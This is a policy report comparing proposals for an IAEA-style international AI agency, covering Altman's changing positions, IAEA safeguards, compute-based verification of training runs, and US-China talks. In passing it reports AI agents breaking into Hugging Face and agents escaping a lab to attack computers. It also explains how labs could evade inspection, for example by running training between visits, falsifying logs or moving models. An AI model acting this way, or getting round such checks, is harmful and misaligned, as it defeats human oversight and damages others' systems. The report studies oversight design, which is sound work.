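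An international agency would depend on national governments to make companies comply, and the US government would matter most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. Congress could require a lab in California to admit international inspectors. Federal officials could also develop methods for defining incidents, judging safety cases and certifying evaluators, which the agency could then use. Stan reported that 21 countries and the European Union called on September 22 for international oversight of frontier AI. OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a global push for standards on AI that improves itself.

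The American system of late 2026 would be hard to build on, though. Other countries cannot adopt a framework they cannot read, and the NSA is unlikely to share its classified tests widely. If the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments, it could also undo existing cooperation, such as the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Claude Mythos 5. An agency would need more of this kind of access.

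American rules also have limited reach abroad. A Chinese lab owes the SIF no incident reports, and export controls affect it mainly through the foreign chips and technology it needs. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it loses control of them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after that, but only at the right chokepoints. According to Daws, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, listed dialogue with China among his priorities for the SIF, but the tasks reported from the group's first meeting were domestic.

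The SIF's mission makes such a dialogue harder. Trump set it up to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", while an international agency would ask the leading country to accept limits that other countries had helped to set. American officials may sincerely want both safety and the lead. But if they told a foreign government that a model was too dangerous to share, that government would have reason to wonder whether they were protecting safety or America's lead.

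## Altman's calls for an international AI agency since 2023

By the time Altman talked to his staff about endgames, he had been calling for an international AI agency for more than three years. He has repeatedly compared it to the IAEA. The powers he wants for it have changed a good deal, and OpenAI's most detailed recent proposal rules out one that he requested at the start.

### Inspectors and licenses in 2023

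Altman proposed an international AI agency with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in *Governance of superintelligence*, which OpenAI published on May 22, 2023. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The agency could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers complied with safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a developer deployed a model and set its level of security. Tracking compute and energy use would help the agency find the projects it had to watch.

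These powers would apply only above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, which the three men did not quantify. Below it, companies and open-source projects could build models without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", which implies that everyone above it would need a license. They also wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

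The threshold covered development efforts, whether or not they led to a product. Three years later this looks like a good choice, because an agency built on the 2023 plan could have inspected the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, if the model was above the threshold.

Altman and his colleagues also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year, with the new agency backing the agreement. This was an early version of the "speed limits" that Altman reportedly found scarce in the fall of 2026. The alternative they mentioned was a joint project set up by governments. They did not want to stop superintelligence altogether, and they thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the agency's future rules,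 and individual countries could then impose them.

Six days before the essay appeared, Altman had asked the US Senate for similar powers at home. He told a Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a federal agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety standards. He also proposed independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself. He cited the IAEA as a precedent for international rules, while admitting the idea might sound naive. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) noted that he had called regulation "urgent". The revocable license is the closest Altman has come to requesting a government power to halt a developer, though he did not describe it as a way to stop a training run already under way.

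### The retreat from licensing

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe and adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

The question was loaded, because a person can consistently oppose prior approval for ordinary AI products and support licenses for a few superintelligence projects. Altman had drawn roughly that line in 2023. But he did not renew his request for a licensing agency at the hearing, and he has not done so publicly since. The politics had also changed, because the Trump administration had taken office promising to remove obstacles to AI development.

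In an essay later that year, OpenAI recommended that the frontier labs agree on shared safety principles and tell each other about new risks. It compared such an agreement to building codes and fire standards. The comparison is odd for an agreement among companies, since a builder generally cannot open a building that breaks the fire code.

Altman returned to the IAEA comparison at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. He said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI, one that could respond quickly as circumstances changed, but gave few details of its powers. He also warned against leaving the technology in the hands of one company or country. He made much the same objection to the "Eliezer plan" eight months later.

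### Three proposals in the summer of 2026

In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that an IAEA-like organization could include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He said one way to build it would be to connect the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with the AI safety institutes that other countries were creating.

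On June 8, Altman went further than he had in his 2025 testimony, in a plan for OpenAI that he wrote with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organization that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". But they did not explain who would decide that a slowdown was needed or what would happen to a lab that ignored the decision, and they proposed neither inspections nor licenses.

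The Decoder found the request awkward next to the company's goals in the same post, which include building an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argue that making AI safe is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it in time. This is a reasonable defense of automating safety research, but the same automated researcher could also speed up capabilities work, and nothing in the plan would restrain that work until the organization exists.

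The plan came out on the day OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* pointed out that this might make it read more as public relations. The timing invites suspicion, but Altman had been asking for an international agency since 2023, and a promise to slow down is unlikely to attract investors.

OpenAI's domestic proposals from the week before are harder to reconcile with the plan. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the company asked Congress to build a national framework on the safety laws that states had already passed, and to make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's provision-by-provision critique of the blueprint, the evaluator in OpenAI's scheme cannot block a deployment.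 The international organization OpenAI wanted, by contrast, could help slow the whole frontier.

On July 1, Altman proposed a US-led forum of governments and technical experts in a *Financial Times* op-ed. The forum would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and serve as a "governance mechanism over the labs", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). It would also make AI available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Presumably a country that broke the rules would lose access, which is a real penalty for a country with no frontier lab but a much smaller one for China. The "Demis plan" would reward cooperating countries in a similar way, so Altman may see two of the three endgames as more similar than the summaries of his talk suggest.

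SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question, because inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, while outsiders see little of what happens inside a data center. That week, analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that the G7 governments should accept the industry's offer to help set standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

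### Standards without licenses

By September OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company's language had become more urgent. On September 9 Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory safety rules in the United States and for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". In an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman argued that a lab should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, and that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while they compete.

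The formal proposal followed on September 21, two days before Altman was due at the UN Security Council. In OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the company asked the United States to lead other countries in developing standards for frontier models, with particular attention to recursive self-improvement. CAISI would work with safety institutes in ten countries, and with national industry bodies, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. The standards could cover:

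- how to measure progress toward RSI, including how much research inside a company AI does by itself
- human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

OpenAI stressed that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. According to Constantin, OpenAI cited aviation and financial stability as models, fields in which countries share technical standards and keep their authority.

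The proposal would still be useful. Governments would struggle to agree to slow down at a certain level of automated research without a common way to measure it, and a shared severity scale would make it harder for a lab to play down an incident. In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI official said the company wanted the reporting standards to cover incidents in testing as well as after release. But this is an agreement about measurement, whereas in 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could carry out inspections.

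On September 23, Altman asked the Security Council for somewhat more, including common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels between governments and technical experts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He said companies should not train models unless they could make a strong case that the models would stay under human control, but he did not say who should judge that case.

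*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who spoke before Altman, called for licensing of frontier AI. Altman said he largely agreed with Bengio. They seem to agree about the dangers, but two days earlier OpenAI had ruled out licenses as part of its international standards.

Altman also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, Stanciuc reported. OpenAI was in its second pause at the time. About three weeks later, he reportedly told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground. A company can pause for safety and still intend to stay ahead, but if the pause lasts long enough, competitors will overtake it.

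### Which powers came and went

The table covers powers over developers that Altman or OpenAI asked for. A dash means that the power did not feature in the request.

| Occasion | Licensing | Inspection or verification | Slowing or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 2023 | Yes, by a US agency | Independent audits | By revoking a license |
| Essay, May 2023 | Implied above the threshold | Yes, by an international agency | Possible yearly limit on capability growth |
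| Senate, May 2025 | Opposed prior approval | – | – |
| India summit, February 2026 | – | Only by comparison with the IAEA | – |
| Company plan, June 2026 | – | – | Yes, by coordinated action |
| Op-ed, July 2026 | – | Expert analysis of capabilities and risks | – |
| Standards proposal, September 21, 2026 | Ruled out | Shared measurements and incident reports | – |
| Security Council, September 23, 2026 | – | Countries verify compliance | Labs should not train without a strong safety case |

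Altman's proposals have not included licensing since 2023. Inspection became less prominent, then returned in a weaker form, as verification by countries. He raised the idea of slowing down again in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents at OpenAI cannot fully explain why he returned to it. Since then, he has mostly presented it as a goal with no one to enforce it, including in the limits on superintelligence that he and Brockman proposed in November.

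This makes it hard to know what Altman was leaning toward in October. Huxiu describes an agency with inspections above a capability threshold, which closely matches the 2023 essay. If Huxiu took those details from Altman's earlier statements rather than the talk, he may have meant something much closer to the September standards, which would leave every enforcement decision to national governments.

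### Objections and OpenAI's replies

Critics suspect that AI executives endorse global bodies because these would take years to negotiate, while a legislature can pass a binding law in months. OpenAI's record lends this some support. Two days after the 2023 essay, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, though he took this back within days. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety at the largest AI developers, arguing that the federal government should handle the matter. OpenAI later used global standards that barely existed to argue against separate state rules, asking Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter to harmonize California's rules with national standards and with global ones that it described as still "emerging".

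Lehane's September article comes closest to an answer, although he does not name any critics. He wrote that the United States needed credible standards at home before it could lead abroad, and that OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He listed state laws the company had supported and endorsed four more California bills, conceding that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them. One of the four regulates companies that make synthetic genes, another protects children who use companion chatbots, and the other two deal with auditors and independent assessors. The endorsements have some value, but as Lehane described the bills, none would let a government stop a training run. He promised to support serious federal legislation but did not commit OpenAI to a particular bill.

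Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). OpenAI had just asked the US government to lead. As long as Washington refuses, Altman can call for an international agency with little risk that it will inspect OpenAI. That doesn't show he is insincere, and he did make the request in front of officials who opposed it, but it means nobody has yet tested his commitment.

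China called for shared global governance at the same meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). OpenAI's position on including China has varied. Lehane spoke in May of a body that China might join, but China is not among the ten countries in the September proposal. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* describes democracies developing common standards under American leadership.

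Travel limits are a practical obstacle even if China joins. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Such limits would most affect a forum led from Washington. If the people who build China's models cannot meet their foreign counterparts, China might send officials who know little about the work, and the agency would be ineffective however many countries signed its charter.

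The objection about travel is serious, but it probably does not rule out every kind of agency. The IAEA began work in 1957, when the Soviet Union tightly controlled its scientists' travel, and it could meet in neutral Vienna. Inspection depends more on a country admitting foreigners than on letting its researchers leave. Some cooperation needs even less contact. Curi reported that on the weekend before Altman's briefing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Officials could run that without researchers. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have responded publicly to the objection.

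## How the IAEA inspects states and what would carry over to AI

IAEA inspectors check whether the nuclear material a government has declared is still where the government reported it. Since the 1990s they have also searched more widely for anything the government left out of its declaration. The agency does not guard nuclear material, and it cannot shut down a reactor. If inspectors find a problem, they report it, and other countries decide what to do.

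### The bargain behind the inspections

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Its statute, which came into force in July 1957, gave it the job of spreading civilian nuclear technology while ensuring that nobody used its help for military purposes. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) dates the first field inspection to 1962 and the first agreements covering all of a country's nuclear material to 1972.

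Those agreements followed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five with nuclear weapons, promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The five are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.

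The treaty does not require those five to accept inspections. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, inspectors cover only selected facilities in these countries, under voluntary agreements that let the governments withdraw material. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards on particular items.

The agency therefore has the least power over the countries with the most advanced weapons programs. An AI agency modeled on it would be weakest in the United States and China, where nearly all the frontier labs are. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow may be a better precedent for AI, because each side let the other's inspectors into its bases.

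### From a declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where, then reports whatever enters or leaves each area of a plant. From time to time the operator measures the stock, and inspectors check the measurements against the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The gap is rarely exactly zero, because instruments are imperfect. Inspectors have to judge whether it is too large for measurement error to explain.

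To decide how large a gap matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the material could go into a weapon without further enrichment or separation from spent fuel. The goal is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

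The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are too large and should be cut about eightfold, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That would lower the plutonium figure to about 1 kilogram. But at large plants, measurement error can exceed even the present figure. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

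Inspectors cannot constantly recount all the material, so they seal containers and install cameras where someone might remove it. If a seal is broken, inspectors know what to recount, though the break does not prove theft. Most inspections are routine visits to declared facilities. The agency can also ask for a special inspection elsewhere if a government's information seems inadequate, though it has rarely done so.

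In 1997 the IAEA added stronger rules, called the Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it must declare more, including its uranium mines and the factories that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that pick up microscopic traces of enriched uranium. The protocol is voluntary, and the IAEA at one point counted 136 countries with one in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

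When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 countries. The Board can call on the government to correct the violation, and it can report the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and those members are the same five nuclear-weapon states.

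### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

In the 1980s the agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. The agency's records gave little sign of it, because most of the secret work used undeclared material and equipment. Inspectors uncovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. The discovery led to the Additional Protocol. In early 2003 inspectors with similar powers correctly found no evidence that Iraq had revived the program, but the United States still invaded.

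The accounting worked better in North Korea, where the agency caught a violation 14 years before the country's first bomb test but could not prevent the test. In 1992 inspectors analyzed samples and found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which urged the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the program in 1994. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. By 2019, the agency was following the program from outside the country and staying ready to return, according to the IAEA (2020).

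Iran shows how inspectors can lose access when other countries use force to uphold the rules. An exile group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. A 2015 agreement brought much closer monitoring, but the United States left it in 2018, and Iran went on to enrich uranium well past the agreed limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran has not let inspectors into those sites since.

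Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported in November that Iran's last known stockpile included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

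At a Board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran says, according to Newsday, that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran has its own reasons to hide the stockpile, but any government that had to declare where its AI data centers were would think of the same argument, because the list would be useful to an attacker.

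### Chips, data centers and training runs

People who want to apply nuclear safeguards to AI usually start with chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and a few companies make nearly all of them. Inspectors can also count chips, but not algorithms or talent. The table shows what might correspond in AI to the other parts of the nuclear system.

| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for AI | Main difference |
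|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Chips stay in place after someone misuses them |
| Reactors and enrichment plants | Data centers | One data center does many kinds of work |
| Enriching uranium or separating plutonium | Training runs | A run can start and finish between visits |
| Significant quantity | A limit on training compute | Better algorithms reduce the compute needed |
| Seals and cameras | Sensors, network monitors and logs kept by chips | Much of the technology does not exist yet |
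| Wider access under the Additional Protocol | Searches for undeclared data centers | Small clusters of chips are hard to find |
| Referral to the Security Council | No agreed body | The United States and China could veto action against themselves |

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to any agreement that treated Taiwan as a country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

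The most serious problem, in the first row of the table, is that counting a lab's chips does not establish what it has trained with them. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium that goes into a bomb is missing from the store. Chips used for a forbidden training run are still in their racks afterward, so an inspector who counts them finds nothing wrong. In this respect chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, since the number of centrifuges a country has does not establish how far it has enriched its uranium.

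The best-known threshold for AI training is 10^26 operations, the elementary calculations that chips perform. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than that. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

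Consider a data center with 100,000 GPUs. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that each one manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

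A lab could therefore start a run after one monthly inspection and finish it before the next. With a million GPUs of the same kind, the run would take less than three days. It would leave traces, such as electricity records, the data center's logs and the model itself, but the operator could falsify the logs and move the model elsewhere.

The IAEA bases its one-month goal on how long a state would need to turn material into a weapon. For AI, the same reasoning gives a period of days, so occasional visits would not be enough. An AI agency would need instruments that continuously record what the chips are doing. The IAEA already uses some unattended monitors, though watching a store of uranium is much simpler than reconstructing a computation.

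### Instruments for AI inspectors

The most detailed study of such instruments is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They adapted a framework that the IAEA uses and interviewed 18 experts. In their scheme, companies declare their large computing clusters and the work they do on them, and inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The declared work is what the company really did.
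- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no large-scale work that the company left out.
- There are no large undeclared clusters.

A cheater needs only one weak point, so the system is about as good as the weakest of its four checks. Iraq kept its program secret for years because the agency checked declared material carefully and hardly looked for anything else.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points on its own. The last column gives the main obstacles as of July 2025.

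| Layer | How it would work | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Well-tested designs, and their adoption by chipmakers |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Suitable taps, and a way to identify the work from the data |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and trusted computers rerun samples of it | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for faked training records |
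| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Evidence of how well they would work |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Reliable ways to catch liars |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for hidden clusters and false declarations | Evidence that outsiders can check |

The taps and sensors would also need small computer clusters that both the inspectors and the inspected country could trust. These would process the evidence and release only a short answer, such as whether a training run complied. Otherwise, examining the run could reveal the model and the methods behind it, which are the most valuable things a lab owns. This problem hardly arises when inspectors weigh plutonium, because they learn only its weight.

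Some of the technology needed to inspect AI already exists. Nvidia and other companies build Confidential Computing into their chips, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group. But Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could get past current versions, and an agency for superintelligence would have to guard against attacks by governments.

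The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, since they need no new hardware. They work best when a violation needs many accomplices, any of whom might talk, but AI is reducing the number needed. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem in 2026, and a lab that could do most of its research this way would have fewer employees to keep quiet. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for sharing information, which suggests that employees would need strong legal protection before they spoke to foreign inspectors.

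Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped found, have drafted a full treaty that is much stricter than anything Altman has proposed. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American figure. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the IAEA has no comparable power over reactors.

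Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. A quarterly register would not catch a run that takes a month, and the 100,000-GPU data center could reach 10^24 operations in seven hours, so the draft relies on inspectors having continuing physical access to the chips.

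Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips, and 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations even at optimistic speeds. But the draft also depends on inspectors finding every larger cluster. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. At the speed used above, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the banned level in 29 days. A country could therefore break the treaty with a cluster that inspectors might well overlook, although a run of that size would be far smaller than most frontier training.

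They acknowledge other gaps. In late 2025 they thought chips that securely report their own use would take another two to five years to develop, and they had seen little progress in the previous year. They also concede that governments lack the will to adopt the treaty, so they suggest starting with openness and confidence-building, then adding restrictions in stages.

### Copied models and better algorithms

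A country that gives up its nuclear weapons can prove it fairly well. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, and the IAEA later checked its records and nuclear material. A lab could not prove that it had destroyed a model, because a copy fits on a portable drive. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Even if inspectors caught an illegal training run the day after it ended, they could not be sure of finding every copy of the model.

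Many models can no longer be recalled. Scher and colleagues estimated that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and that anyone could download many of them. Their draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, which might prevent large improvements, but it does not try to stop people from using the models.

Better algorithms are the harder problem for an agency that counts compute. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends heavily on physics, and the IAEA has used a figure of 8 kilograms for decades. But the compute needed for a given level of AI ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which the 100,000-GPU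 data center could perform in about a day.

Even in 2025, a threshold of 10^26 training operations was a poor guide to which models were close to the frontier. Many near-frontier models used only slightly more than 10^24 operations, according to Scher and colleagues. Their examples include the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10^24. An agency that inspected only training runs above 10^26 would have missed both.

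An agency could instead regulate the total compute a developer controls, whatever the size of each run. That would be harder to evade, since better algorithms do not make a large data center less visible, but it would also subject many harmless activities to inspection. OpenAI's leaders have suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as an alternative metric.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute can hold indefinitely. They would have inspectors focus on the largest projects, so that governments learn what the newest models can do and prepare defenses before others can build equivalent models cheaply. Such an agency would not have to catch everyone. Its value would depend on how long after the first dangerous model the first cheap copy appeared, and on how well governments used that time.

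Scher and colleagues want to stop superintelligence altogether rather than delay it, so they would restrict research on better algorithms. Training runs that needed approval could use only methods from an approved list, and the director of the treaty's technical body could lower the compute limits immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think the treaty would fail without it. If compute stayed constant while algorithms improved threefold a year, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and inspectors would have to monitor people's homes.

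The restriction makes sense if one accepts its aim, but it would be very hard to verify because a new algorithm takes up almost no space and a researcher can test early versions on a few chips. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and whistleblowers. That argument was reasonable in 2025 but is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research.

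### The talks between the United States and China

An agency could inspect the leading AI powers only with their consent, and so far their governments have agreed to much less. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

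During Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

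The closest nuclear precedent for the channel is the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted at the IAEA in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It obliges a country to warn others of an accident whose fallout might cross borders. Governments agreed to it quickly, partly because it required little of them in normal times. A similar arrangement for AI could be useful, since agents that escape from one country's lab can attack computers in another within minutes. But it would depend on the country where the incident began to notice it and report it honestly.

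EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the U.S.-China channel or what would happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November 10 speech that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Governments would need shared tests to agree on which models were too dangerous. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

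Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19 that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent, whose remarks appeared in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Inspectors would struggle to check this because there is little evidence of whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or simply approved it.

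That same week the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Countries joined the NPT partly because it offered civilian nuclear technology to those that accepted inspection, and an AI agreement could offer chips on similar terms. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how a buyer used its chips, the United States could replace some of its sweeping export bans with narrower rules. Such an offer may be losing its appeal to China, though. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under license, while it tries to build its own supply. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

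## The "Demis plan": one joint institution for frontier AI

Under the "Demis plan", the labs would stop competing and develop frontier AI through one institution, whereas an international agency would try to supervise labs that still compete. Altman's version goes much further than Hassabis's own idea, which was a center for joint research modeled on the physics laboratory CERN.

### What Hassabis proposed

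Hassabis first suggested the idea about ten years ago, not long after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but neither Xinzhiyuan nor Long names the occasion. The best-known versions are more recent. In a 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast, he said the company might have to stop improving its systems for a while as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. It would use the pause to bring in leading mathematicians and scientists to study the systems. In October 2023 he told *The Guardian* that he would eventually like to see an equivalent of CERN for AI safety.

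By early 2025 he was describing three bodies. An international research center would work at the frontier of AGI and try to make it as safe as possible. An agency like the IAEA would watch for dangerous projects elsewhere, and a kind of technical United Nations would give many countries a say in how people used the results. In January 2026 he talked again about a CERN for AI and about taking the final steps to AGI with scientific rigor.

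The center's subject had therefore grown from safety research to AGI itself, which affects whether it would absorb companies. A safety laboratory could exist alongside OpenAI and Google, as CERN does alongside universities. But if an international center took the final steps to AGI, the companies would have to stop short of them or join in. Hassabis does not appear to have proposed a merger, but he left open what would happen to the companies, and Altman's version is one possible answer.

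Hassabis has not sounded confident that governments would agree. Axios (2025) reported from a Paris summit that he thought AI rules would work only if most nations accepted them, and that getting nations to agree was becoming harder. The United States and the United Kingdom had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety. In April 2026 he said there should ideally be more international coordination, "although that's very hard with geopolitics as it is today", according to Fortune (2026).

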